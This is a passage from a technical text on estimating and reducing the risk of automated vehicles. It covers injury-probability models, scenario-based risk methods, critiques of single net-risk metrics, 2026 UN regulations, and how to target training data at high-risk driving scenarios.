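$$h = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-(-6.068 + 0.1\,\Delta v + 0.6234\,b)\right]}$$

Here $h$ is the probability of a moderate injury or worse, $\Delta v$ is in metres per second, and $b$ is 1 for people wearing a seat belt and −1 for people without one. For an impact at 20 m/s between equal cars, $\Delta v$ is 10 m/s. The printed formula then gives 1.2% with a belt and 0.3% without one, but these two values should be swapped.

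The plus sign before the belt term is probably a misprint. As printed, the formula gives a belted occupant at least a 0.43% chance of injury, even at zero speed, but in the case study below only about 0.2% of crashes lead to an injury. Reversing the sign gives 0.3% with a belt and 1.2% without one. With the sign reversed, a belted occupant still has only a 0.9% chance of injury at an impact speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h), which seems low. If Kusano and Gabler fitted the speed coefficient to speeds in km/h, the case study understates the harm in fast crashes.

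Engineers calculate the loss for a class by averaging the injury probability over all its collisions. Using the injury probability at the average speed instead can give a very different answer. Suppose half the collisions in class C happen at 20 km/h, where 2% of pedestrians suffer a serious injury, and half at 60 km/h, where 28% do. The loss is 0.15, as in the worked example. If the probability at the average speed of 40 km/h is 8%, the estimate would drop to 0.08.

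Loss also depends on the driving system. A new version that brakes half a second earlier but still hits the pedestrian has the same violation probability and a lower loss.

### De Gelder's six steps

The method of de Gelder and colleagues puts exposure, collisions and injuries together in six steps:

1. List the scenario classes in the ODD.
2. Estimate each class's exposure from recorded driving.
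3. Simulate the vehicle in scenarios drawn from the recorded distribution.
4. Estimate the probability of a collision. To do this efficiently, the program takes the 200 most dangerous of 10,000 runs, builds a new sampling distribution around them, and uses importance sampling.
5. Convert each simulated collision into a probability of injury and average the results.
6. Multiply this average by the exposure.

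In the notation of the earlier sections, step 5 is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i)\,I(x_i)\,\frac{Op(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a collision, $h(x_i)$ is the probability of injury in that collision, and the fraction is the importance-sampling weight. The result, $\hat r$, is the expected number of injuries per encounter.

To match the terms of ISO 26262, de Gelder and colleagues run the simulations with and without a human driver as backup. They call the injury rate without the driver "severity". Controllability, as before, is the fraction of that harm that remains with the driver. The risk is then

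$$\text{risk} = \text{exposure} \times \text{severity} \times \text{controllability}$$

This "severity" already includes the probability of a collision, so it is not the same as the loss in the worked example.

### A cruise control in three kinds of scenario

De Gelder and colleagues tried the method on an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles. It uses a short formula instead of a DNN and receives the exact gap and speeds. A simulated driver takes over either after a collision warning, with an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds, or on seeing that the car is approaching another vehicle much too fast.

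| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Severity (injuries per million encounters without the driver) | Controllability | Risk (injuries per million hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle brakes | 20.6 | 11.2 | 0.025 | 5.7 |
| Cut-in | 4.7 | about 3.7 | almost 1 | 17.5 |
| Approach to a slower vehicle | 4.6 | 21.2 | 0.000008 | 0.0008 |

Cut-ins have the lowest severity but the highest risk, because the driver has almost no time to intervene. When the vehicle approaches a slower one, the driver prevents nearly every injury, but that estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate.

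For a vehicle with no human backup, cut-ins go from the riskiest class to the least risky. Multiplying exposure by severity alone gives about 231 injuries per million hours when the lead vehicle brakes, 98 for slower vehicles and still about 17.5 for cut-ins. The total is about 15 times as high as with the driver.

The researchers also added two adverse conditions. When they halved the car's maximum braking to 3 m/s², the risk from braking lead vehicles rose about fiftyfold. When they limited the driver's view to 60 metres, the risk rose only in the approach to a slower vehicle, where the driver needs to see furthest. They suggest that developers could add a subsystem that detects poor visibility and slows the car.

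These figures assume the condition is always present. If weak braking applied 1% of the time, the risk from braking lead vehicles would rise from 5.7 to about 8.5 injuries per million hours. That calculation treats weak braking as independent of the traffic, but a slippery road also changes how other people drive.

Applying the method to a DNN-based vehicle would require adding a realistic perception network, whose errors persist from one image to the next, to the simulation. It would also require many more classes. De Gelder and colleagues mention a list of 67 as a starting point and expect a complex ODD to need more.

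### Numbers and expert ratings

In ISO 26262, experts rate exposure from 0 to 4, and severity and controllability from 0 to 3. Ratings that total 10 give level D, the most stringent, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. Lower totals, or a zero in any rating, add no special requirements.

Small disagreements between experts can greatly change the estimated risk. If one expert rates a hazard 4, 3 and 3 and another rates it 3, 2 and 2, the first assigns level D and the second level A. Each point represents roughly a factor of ten in risk, so their ratings imply risks that differ by a factor of about 1,000. De Gelder and colleagues cite an experiment by Khastgir and others that found low reliability in such ratings.

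The ratings also differ from a risk estimate in that they describe how serious a malfunction would be in a given situation, so that developers know how hard to work to prevent it. Retraining a network to halve its violation probability in class C would halve the class's risk but would not normally change the rating.

A DNN that misses a pedestrian in glare may not be malfunctioning, so this case falls under ISO 21448. In that standard, the network's weakness is a functional insufficiency and the glare is a triggering condition. The standard uses exposure, severity and controllability to determine how much validation the system needs, but does not assign a level from A to D. The 2021 draft included statistical methods and expressed the three quantities as probabilities. De Gelder and colleagues objected that the draft gave no method for estimating them.

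Op den Camp and colleagues point out that following both standards still doesn't guarantee a safe response in every situation. A newer document, ISO/TS 5083, covers the safety of vehicles that drive themselves in at least some conditions, from design to use on the road. The British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025), gives guidance on achieving safety and demonstrating it. According to BSI, it exempts systems that were already in use or development when it came out.

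A numerical estimate can distinguish a vehicle with 2 injuries per million hours from one with 4, but it still depends on judgement. In the cruise-control study, the researchers chose the three classes, the injury cut-off and the driver model, and assumed that everyone wears a seat belt. Another engineer can alter one of these assumptions and see how much the estimate changes, which is harder to do with an expert's decision to give a rating of 2 instead of 3.

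### Uncertainty in the total

In the worked example, class C's violation probability was exactly 0.0002. Suppose the engineers know only that it lies between 0.0001 and 0.0005. With 50,000 encounters and a loss of 0.15, class C then contributes between 0.75 and 3.75 serious injuries per million hours. The other three classes add 0.82, so the total risk lies between 1.57 and 4.57.

If the limit for release were 3 serious injuries, this range would not show whether the risk is within it. The engineers would have to show that class C's violation probability is below about 0.00029. More tests of class A would not help, because even doubling its risk would add only 0.02.

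The total risk is more uncertain if the classes share a source of error. Suppose each class's risk estimate has a standard error of 50%. The total of 2.32 then has a standard error of about 0.80 if the errors are independent, but 1.16 if they all come from one cause, such as a simulator that makes pedestrians too easy to see. Shared errors are likely when the same network and simulator produce every estimate.

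De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, extend the six-step method to estimate some of this uncertainty. They consider three sources:

- The number of encounters varies from hour to hour, so the exposure is uncertain.
- The recorded scenarios are only a sample. The program draws a new set of the same size from them, with some scenarios repeated and others left out, and estimates the collision probability again. It does this 1,000 times and measures how much the answer varies, a technique called bootstrapping. It reuses the same simulation runs with new weights, which saves a lot of computing.
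- The number of simulations is limited, which gives the usual sampling error.

If $e$ is the exposure and $p$ the collision probability, with standard errors $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_p$, the variance of their product is

$$\text{Var}(\hat e\,\hat p) = e^2\sigma_p^2 + p^2\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_e^2\sigma_p^2$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the sum of the variances from the limited recordings and the limited simulations. The formula assumes that the errors in $e$ and $p$ are independent.

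They applied this to the same cruise control and the same 63 hours of driving, but counted crashes instead of injuries and assumed that the driver never intervened.

| Scenario | Crashes per hour | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle brakes | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Cut-in | 0.0089 | 0.0066 |
| Approach to a slower vehicle | 0.043 | 0.024 |

De Gelder and Op den Camp think the crash rate for braking lead vehicles is probably unacceptable, and they chose the simple controller to demonstrate the method. In all three classes, the limited number of recordings caused at least ten times as much error in the collision probability as the limited number of simulations, so running more simulations would barely reduce the total error. A single recording, in which a vehicle driving at 27.9 m/s approached one driving at 11.5 m/s, visibly raised the estimated risk for its class.

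For cut-ins, two standard errors below the estimate is a negative crash rate, so the usual symmetric interval doesn't fit. The calculation also leaves out errors in the simulator, differences between the recorded roads and the ODD, and missing scenario classes.

### Is expected loss enough to decide on release?

The argument for deciding by expected loss is that if one vehicle injures fewer people than another on the same roads, choosing it prevents some injuries. Op den Camp and colleagues add that officials and the public already understand risk. Kalra and Groves of RAND argued in 2017 for deploying automated vehicles once they are somewhat safer than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect.

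Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that lower total harm is necessary but not sufficient for safety. Several of their objections concern information lost when engineers add all harm into one number.

### Rare disasters

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas a whole fleet can run the same network. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty software update or a large power cut could cause many crashes at once.

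Two hypothetical fleets each drive a million hours a year. Fleet 1 averages 2.32 serious injuries a year, all from unrelated events. Fleet 2 averages only 1.32 from unrelated events, but each year it also has a 1% chance of a faulty update that seriously injures 100 people. Its expected loss is 1.32 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.32, the same as Fleet 1's.

Conditional value at risk measures the difference. At a level of 99%, it is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. In general,

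$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \text{VaR}_u\,du$$

where $\text{VaR}_u$, the value at risk, is the smallest loss that a year stays at or below with probability at least $u$. If Fleet 1's injuries follow a Poisson distribution, its conditional value at risk at 99% is about 7 serious injuries. Fleet 2's is about 101.

One serious argument for expected loss is that both fleets injure the same number of people in the long run, and that an injury is no worse when 99 others happen in the same week. But an operator may replace its network every few months, so one version may not be in use long enough for its injuries to average out. The 1% figure is also mostly guesswork, because nobody has data on hundreds of faulty updates. If it were 3%, Fleet 2's expected loss would be 4.32.

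The level is also a choice, and at 90% the figures are about 5 and 13, so the gap is much smaller. Engineers can't calculate either figure from the risk formula alone, because exposure, violation probability and loss don't show whether failures happen together.

Operators can reduce the danger without settling the argument. If Fleet 2 first sends each update to 1% of its vehicles and catches the fault there, the update injures about one person instead of 100. This lowers both the expected loss and the conditional value at risk.

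### Risk moved onto pedestrians

In the worked example, only class A harms people in vehicles. The other three classes account for 2.30 of the 2.32 serious injuries per million hours, all to pedestrians. Suppose human drivers on the same roads cause 3.5 serious injuries per million hours, 2.0 to people in vehicles and 1.5 to pedestrians. The automated vehicle would then reduce total serious injuries by about a third but increase those to pedestrians by more than half, from 1.5 to 2.30.

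Pedestrians get little of the benefit and did not choose the risk. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 report for the European Commission, which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if the total falls. Engineers can check this by splitting the loss by group. If $\ell_{c,g}$ is the expected harm to group $g$ from a violation in class $c$, that group's risk is

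$$R_g = \sum_c e_c\,p_c\,\ell_{c,g}$$

A strict version of this rule could block a vehicle for leaving one group slightly worse off, even if it saves many lives. Most people are also pedestrians at some times and passengers at others, though this second objection is weaker for children and people who cannot afford a car.

The rule is also hard to apply to many small groups. If a vehicle made no difference to any of 20 groups, and researchers tested each group separately with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one group that seemed worse off. The groups therefore need to be few and fixed in advance.

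A related problem arises within a single crash, where a planner that always minimised expected harm might swerve into one bystander to save two passengers. Koopman and Widen suggest that, for now, the car should be allowed to reduce harm once it seems likely, but not by steering into anyone who was not already in danger.

### A dangerous class inside a low total

Class D contributes only 17% of the risk, but the vehicle hits the pedestrian in one of every hundred class D encounters. Koopman and Widen give a more extreme hypothetical, in which automated vehicles prevent 90% of pedestrian deaths but cause all the remaining ones by rolling through stop signs. They doubt the public would accept this. An otherwise excellent record would not excuse a human driver in court for running a stop sign.

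US regulators also tend to act on particular faults, so a vehicle whose total risk is acceptable can still be recalled. Tesla, for example, recalled cars for failing to stop completely at stop signs, regardless of their overall crash rate.

One answer is to limit the violation probability in every class as well as the total risk. But the result then depends on how engineers define the classes. With a limit of 0.001, the vehicle fails in class D, where the probability is 0.01. If a developer merges C and D into "pedestrian at night", the combined probability is 12 collisions in 50,200 encounters, or 0.00024, and the vehicle passes. Splitting classes makes the vehicle more likely to fail, because almost any class contains a few very dangerous scenarios.

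A fixed limit could also fail a vehicle for crashes that no driver could avoid. Comparing the vehicle with a good human driver in each class is fairer. If such a driver would hit 2% of the pedestrians in class D, the vehicle's rate of 1% is an improvement. If the driver would hit 0.1%, the vehicle has a serious weakness, even though its total risk is the same in both cases.

### Harms without a common unit

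Suppose vehicle 1 causes 2 deaths and 10 serious injuries over a certain distance, and vehicle 2 causes 1 death and 25 serious injuries over the same distance. If a death counts as 10 serious injuries, vehicle 1 has the lower total loss, equivalent to 30 serious injuries compared with 35. If a death counts as 20, vehicle 2 has the lower loss, 45 compared with 50. The ranking changes when a death counts as 15 serious injuries, and crash data can't determine how many a death should count as.

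Some harms are even harder to convert. Koopman and Widen mention driverless cars that get in the way of emergency services. A car that blocks an ambulance for two minutes may not hit anything, and the effect of the delay on the patient is difficult to estimate.

A defender of a single measure can reply that any decision to release or hold back a vehicle implies some exchange rate between deaths, injuries and delays, so it is better to state one. Engineers can state a rate without claiming it is correct. They can also report each kind of loss separately, then check whether the decision changes over a reasonable range of rates. If one vehicle does better on every measure, they don't need an exchange rate.

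### Acceptance criteria

Engineers and regulators use several principles to decide how much risk to accept. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, list these among the ways to argue that no unreasonable risk remains:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
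| GAMAB (from the French for "at least as good overall") | Be at least as safe as current road traffic |
| MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) | Keep deaths below a set rate, for example per hour of operation |
| Positive risk balance | Cause less harm than human drivers |

A vehicle can satisfy one of these principles and fail another. A vehicle with 2.32 serious injuries per million hours has a positive risk balance if human drivers cause 3.5. But if a cheap change to its headlights would prevent half the collisions in class C, the vehicle would probably fail ALARP until the developer made the change.

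A positive risk balance also depends on which human drivers the vehicle is compared with. According to Koopman and Widen, deaths per mile in Pennsylvania differ by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road. The age of the cars matters too. Suppose the figure of 3.5 comes from an ordinary mix of cars, many without automatic emergency braking. If people driving the new model manually, with emergency braking, would cause only 2.0 serious injuries, then turning on the automation raises the risk by 16%. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the benefit of emergency braking hides the harm caused by the automated driver.

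It is also unclear how much safer the vehicle should be. Koopman and Widen cite a survey-based study by Liu and others, in which respondents would tolerate a vehicle four to five times as safe as a human driver but would broadly accept only one a hundred times as safe. Under the first standard, the limit in the example would be between 0.7 and 0.9 serious injuries per million hours, which class C alone exceeds.

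### What regulators require in 2026

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to be free of "unreasonable risks" to occupants and other road users, as Op den Camp and colleagues report. The system must also not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, similarly requires manufacturers to provide documents demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime.

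The UN has since written broader rules. In January 2026, a working party approved a draft that requires an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

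The two texts are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The second is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement, and it is not yet in force. It was received on 28 July, and countries have six months to object (United Nations, 2026), so it cannot count as adopted before late January 2027.

Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their test environments are credible, and monitor their vehicles after release, according to UN News (2026). They must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the global regulation sets no single numerical performance limit. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that both drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring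 than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A scenario-based risk estimate can be part of a safety case, but the manufacturer has to justify the limit it uses. The comparison with a competent and careful driver is also open to interpretation, because it can be made on total risk or class by class. Suppose such a driver would have a collision probability of 0.0003 in class C and 0.008 in class D, while the automated vehicle has 0.0002 and 0.01. The vehicle's combined risk in the two classes is 1.9 serious injuries per million hours, compared with 2.57 for the driver, so it passes on total risk. It fails class by class because it is more likely than the driver to collide in class D.

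In May 2026, the UK proposed explanatory text under which manufacturers would be asked to explain how they define and apply this standard. The proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), allows for different approaches, such as comparing the vehicle with a model of a reference driver or assessing particular behaviours. The guidance document is due to go to the UN forum at its session of 16 to 20 November 2026.

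## Directing training data to high-risk scenarios

Developers can also use risk estimates to decide what training data to collect next. The simplest plan is to collect more data for the scenario classes with the highest risk, but new data might prevent more harm in another class, and retraining can make the vehicle worse at something else.

### The retraining loop

Developers repeat five steps:

1. They estimate the risk of each scenario class for the current version of the driving system.
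2. They choose the classes that need more training data.
3. They obtain the data by searching the fleet's existing recordings, recording new drives or simulating scenarios.
4. They retrain the network on a mixture of old and new data.
5. They estimate the risk again, using scenarios that played no part in the earlier steps.

The last step has to cover every important class, including those with no new data, because retraining can cause new failures in any of them.

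Searching existing recordings takes few resources, but the useful scenarios are hard to find. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a Waymo study of 6.4 million miles of driving, in which 11 rare scenarios, including birds crossing the road, made up 0.03% of the data. They trained a network to score recordings by how dangerous the traffic is, which avoids a slow calculation for every frame. On one dataset, a hazardous recording scored higher than a safe one about 79% of the time.

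This search was designed to find test scenarios, but developers could also use it to find training data. However, the score describes the traffic, not the weaknesses of a particular DNN. A pedestrian who crosses far ahead of the car in strong glare would probably get a low score, even if the network failed to detect them.

Recording more driving data indiscriminately is an inefficient way to fill gaps. Toledo sorted the images in five public driving datasets into scene-graph classes. The largest dataset, CommaAi, had 32 times as many images as nuScenes (522,434 against 16,095) but only about three times as many classes (27,837 against 8,879). He suspects that image resolution also affects the class counts, because the software recognises fewer objects in low-resolution images such as CommaAi's.

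### Four ways to rank the classes

In the worked example, class D ranks first by violation probability, because one in a hundred of its encounters ends in a collision, but class C ranks first by risk, because it accounts for 1.5 of the 2.32 serious injuries per million hours. Neither ranking measures how much the network would improve with more data.

Suppose that 10,000 new clips would cut the violation probability by 20% in class C or by 90% in class D:

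| | C: pedestrian crosses, night | D: pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, night |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 0.0002 | 0.01 |
| Serious injuries per million hours | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Reduction from 10,000 clips | 20% | 90% |
| Serious injuries prevented per million hours | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Class D ranks first by expected risk reduction, although class C carries almost four times the risk. One round of training on class D would leave only 0.04 serious injuries in that class, so the next 10,000 clips should go to class C.

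The ranking also depends on how much effort the clips take to obtain. A fleet encounters class C once in 20 hours and class D once in 5,000, so recording 10,000 encounters would take 200,000 hours for class C and 50 million for class D. Per hour of recording, class C data would prevent about 200 times as much harm as class D data. In a simulator, a clip of either class takes about the same effort to produce, so class D ranks first again.

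A general version of this rule gives each class $c$ the score

$$G_c = \frac{1}{k_c}\sum_j e_j\,\ell_j\,(p_j - p_j')$$

where $k_c$ is the cost of the new data for class $c$, $e_j$ and $\ell_j$ are the exposure and loss of class $j$, $p_j$ is its current violation probability, and $p_j'$ is the one expected after retraining. The sum covers all the classes, so new failures elsewhere lower the score.

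Predicting $p_j'$ is the difficulty. Developers can train trial versions on 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 clips and extrapolate, but small improvements are hard to measure. To detect a 20% reduction in class C, they would need about 900,000 plain tests of each version just to make the expected difference twice its standard error. Importance sampling would reduce that number, and so would measuring something more common than collisions, such as pedestrians that the detector misses for a dangerously long time.

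Ranking by uncertainty is more useful for choosing tests than for choosing training data. In an earlier example, one collision in 5,000 night crossings meant class C's risk could be anywhere from 0.04 to about 8 serious injuries per million hours. More tests might show that the class needs no new training data.

Developers can also look for images the network is uncertain about. They might train several copies of a detector and label the images on which the copies disagree. This method will not find images on which all the copies are confident and wrong. It may also select images that nobody could interpret, such as one of a dark shape 200 metres away.

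### Training more often on hard scenarios

*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), an early large experiment from Waymo, divided more than 14,000 hours of fleet driving into over five million ten-second segments. In about half of a sample the team inspected, no other road user was moving.

To find the hard segments, they used results from simulations in which several experimental planners drove through recorded situations. They trained a "difficulty model" on 5,600 segments in which a planner caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which it did not. The model takes only the recorded segment as input, so it can score new recordings without further simulation.

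They then trained a different planner to imitate the recorded driving, giving it different selections of data. They tested each version on 20,000 randomly chosen segments and averaged the results over ten training runs. A failure means a collision, leaving the road or leaving the route:

| Training data | Collisions | All failures | Distance covered, compared with the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
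| All segments | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39% | 3.66% | 79.4% |
| Gradual shift towards hard segments | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

The random tenth worked as well as the full dataset, so most of the ordinary data added almost nothing. The gradual shift also used a tenth of the data and had the lowest failure rate in the table. By the end of training, about 35% of its samples came from the hardest tenth of the segments and about 1% from the easiest. Collisions fell from 1.46% to 1.25%, a difference of about two standard errors, which is moderate evidence of a real reduction.

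Training the planner only on the hardest tenth of segments caused problems on the easier ones. It did no better there than the planner trained on a random tenth, and it was particularly bad at staying on the road and following its route.

Bronstein and colleagues also tried choosing segments according to the planner's current errors. One version reduced the collision rate to 1.06%. When they added weights to cancel the oversampling, as importance sampling does in tests, the rate rose to 1.99%, worse than with ordinary training. Such weights may undo the extra emphasis on hard cases in training and can also make learning less stable.

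The difficulty score is closer to a violation probability than to a risk, because it ignores how severe a collision would be. Exposure still has some influence, since common kinds of hard segments appear more often in the recordings. The scores are also uncalibrated, so developers can use them to sort segments but not to calculate injuries per hour.

A segment that is hard for one version of a network may be easy for the next. In *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023) therefore updated the scores during training. They used a library of 65,494 simulated scenarios in which one to four other cars try to cause a crash on a straight, three-lane highway. In each of ten rounds, they ran the current driving network on 4,096 random scenarios and used the results to train a second network to predict accidents. They used its predictions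 to choose 128 scenarios from the whole library, favouring those most likely to end in an accident, and trained the driving network on these by trial and error.

The untrained network avoided an accident in 62.0% of the scenarios. The individualised selection raised this to 79.8%, compared with 75.4% for random selection and 77.5% for training only on failures. The 2.3-point difference between individualised selection and training only on failures is about as large as the reported variation between training runs.

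Niu and colleagues also measured forgetting. Of the scenarios that the untrained network had passed, 9.7% ended in an accident after individualised training, compared with 12.6% after random selection and 12.1% after training only on failures. But the car drove less smoothly after individualised training, with an average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 5.7 m/s³, compared with 3.7 m/s³ after random selection.

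These tests used the same library as the training, but the network trained on at most 1,280 scenarios, or 2% of the library, so memorising them could explain little of the gain. The greater limitation is that every scenario in the library is an attack on a short stretch of highway, so the results do not show whether the network became safer in ordinary traffic.

### Training on generated scenarios

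In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both dangerous scenarios and their ordinary counterparts. Their program starts with an ordinary scene and changes it as little as possible to make another car do something dangerous. They describe the danger in signal temporal logic. In a cut-in, for example, the other car must enter the lane within four seconds and end up between 1 and 15 metres ahead.

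The program also works out how the automated car should avoid the crash, starting 0.6 seconds after the danger becomes visible. The network learns to imitate this response. Each condition specifies which car the program may move. Without that restriction, the share of usable scenarios fell from 71% to 1%, because the program kept the automated car safe by moving the attacking car out of the way.

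They used the scenarios to retrain Diffusion Planner, a neural network that plans from the positions of other vehicles instead of camera images. The new scenarios made up one ninth of the training samples, and the rest came from the network's original training data. The tests included 616 dangerous scenarios and the unedited versions of these scenes, 559 in all. A failure was a collision for which the planner was at fault, or leaving the road. The results below are averages over three training runs:

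| Added training data | Failures in dangerous scenarios | Failures in unedited scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 5.4% |
| Unedited training scenes | 40.5% | 4.9% |
| Generated scenarios | 34.0% | 3.3% |
| Generated scenarios, keeping a 1.5-second gap | 26.7% | 1.8% |
| Same, with harder braking by the car ahead | 24.2% | 1.8% |

Training on dangerous scenarios reduced failures in the ordinary versions from about 30 of the 559 scenes to 18, and to 10 with the longer gap. The failure rate did not change on 60 separate recorded drives, but that is too few to detect a modest improvement or decline.

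The comparison with no added data exaggerates the benefit in dangerous scenarios. Zeng and colleagues selected those scenarios partly because the network without added data failed or nearly failed in them. Comparing generated scenarios with unedited training scenes avoids this problem. The failure rate was 34.0% with generated scenarios and 40.5% with unedited scenes.

The largest improvement came from changing the response that the network imitated. With almost the same set of attacks, teaching it to keep a 1.5-second gap reduced failures from 34.0% to 26.7%. The network also became more cautious, and its distance travelled in the unedited scenes fell by 3.7% of the recorded driver's distance, compared with 1.1% for the shorter gap. Longer gaps may also lead to more cut-ins, so developers would have to re-estimate exposure as well as the violation probability.

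The experiment covered only cut-ins and braking on highways. It provides no evidence about camera networks that miss pedestrians at night.

### Changing the objective instead of the data

A network that imitates recorded driving is trained to match the recorded actions, usually with no separate penalty for breaking a safety rule. Toledo adds such a penalty in a method called Training for Property Conformance. Each rule has a condition on the scene and a range of acceptable outputs. For example, if the traffic light is red or yellow, the acceleration must be at most −0.25, on a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1.

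The network then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \sum_i \lambda_i L_i$$

where $L_{\text{imitation}}$ is its error compared with the recorded action, $L_i$ is the distance from its output to the nearest output that satisfies rule $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight of that rule. If the network outputs an acceleration of 0.15 at a red light, $L_i$ is 0.40. If it outputs −0.30, $L_i$ is zero. Each weight starts at zero and increases after every pass through the training data, in proportion to the remaining violations. If the recorded driver broke a rule, the method ignores the recorded action and uses only the penalties.

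Toledo reports that this kind of retraining reduced driving infractions in two driving systems. The retraining still needs enough examples of each situation. For example, if a rule applies in 200 of a dataset's 100,000 images, developers have to create 809 more images where it applies to bring the share to at least 1% of the enlarged dataset.

Some rules do not fit this method. It evaluates one input at a time, so it cannot directly teach a car to stop at a stop sign before continuing. It also needs a single range of acceptable outputs, which excludes a rule such as "steer sharply left or sharply right". The weights depend on how often the network breaks a rule in the training data, not on how much harm those violations cause on the road. Developers can set how fast each weight grows, so they could choose faster growth for the rules whose violations carry the most risk.

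Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, change the objective of an end-to-end network by teaching it which places around the car are more dangerous. A program picks pairs of locations and uses safety rules to decide which is riskier. A place where the car's path would overlap with another road user's at the same moment, for instance, ranks above one that another road user will merely occupy later. If the network gives the two locations risk values $r_1$ and $r_2$, the penalty is

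$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma - y\,(r_1-r_2)\right)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the first location is riskier and −1 if the second is, and $\gamma$ is the required difference. With $\gamma = 1$, values of 0.5 for a spot in a cyclist's path and 0.2 for an empty lane give a penalty of 0.7.

This only requires the network to rank places by danger, so nobody has to decide exactly how much more dangerous one place is than another. The ranking still comes from hand-written rules, and the network will learn any mistakes in them. Tian and colleagues report higher driving scores and success rates in a closed-loop benchmark, and better results on collision-related measures. Their "risk" describes danger within a single scene and does not include how often such scenes occur.

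### When the riskiest class is the wrong target

The case for sending data to the riskiest class depends on four premises:

1. The risk estimate is right.
2. The network fails in that class because it lacks suitable training data.
3. The new data would make those failures less frequent.
4. Retraining would not cause equal or greater harm elsewhere.

Errors in the estimate can change the ranking. If class C's true violation probability were 0.00004 instead of 0.0002, its risk would be 0.3 serious injuries per million hours, below that of classes B and D. A biased simulator could cause an error of this size. Even a correct estimate can lead developers to collect the wrong data if an attribute predicts failures without causing them. For example, they might collect dark images when the problem is glare.

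Some failures come from the limits of the sensors. If glare turns the part of a camera image showing a pedestrian completely white, the image contains no trace of the pedestrian, and training on more images like it will not help the network detect one. Before collecting more data, developers can check whether a person could find the pedestrian in the recorded images. If not, the vehicle may need another sensor or a lower speed.

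Niu and colleagues made a trained network less sensitive to cars ahead and to its left. Scenarios with cars there then made up 28% of those their method selected, instead of 17%, which shows that the method can locate a weakness. They did not report whether training on those scenarios repaired the weakness, and training cannot restore information that never reaches the network.

Class D has a similar limit. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 50 km/h could not stop for a pedestrian who stepped out 12 metres ahead. More images of pedestrians would not prevent such a collision, but recordings of drivers who slow down before passing parked vans might, because the planner would learn from them to approach more slowly.

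Even when a lack of data is the cause, recordings of good drivers may not include the missing examples. A careful driver slows down early for a pedestrian at night, so the recordings show how to approach a crossing but not what to do after noticing someone too late. A network that only imitates these drivers has no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

Toledo found this kind of gap in his simulated dataset. He listed 24 combinations in which a car or truck is very close ahead and the lane to the left is empty, where changing lanes might avoid a crash. The 46,006 images contained none of them, partly because the simulator's built-in driver keeps its distance from other vehicles. Developers can fill such a gap by starting simulated drives from dangerous positions and calculating a safe response, as Zeng and colleagues do for cut-ins and braking.

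The new examples also need enough variety. Another generator that Zeng and colleagues tried produced only 101 valid scenarios. When they repeated these to make up the same one-ninth share of the training samples, the failure rate in dangerous scenarios was 45.0%, up from 36.8% with no added data.

Simulated examples can teach the network to rely on artefacts of the simulator. For example, if every simulated pedestrian has a slightly sharper outline than a real one, the network might learn to detect pedestrians by that outline. Its violation probability would then fall in the simulator but stay the same on real roads. Developers who measured the risk in the same simulator would wrongly conclude that the retraining had made the vehicle safer. They could discover the mistake by testing the network on recordings of real pedestrians.

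Zeng and colleagues made a limited check of this kind by testing on 640 dangerous scenarios from a different generator. Training on their own scenarios with the 1.5-second gap reduced the failure rate on these from 55.3% to 46.5%. The network had therefore learned more than the peculiarities of one generator, though both generators edited the same recorded scenes.

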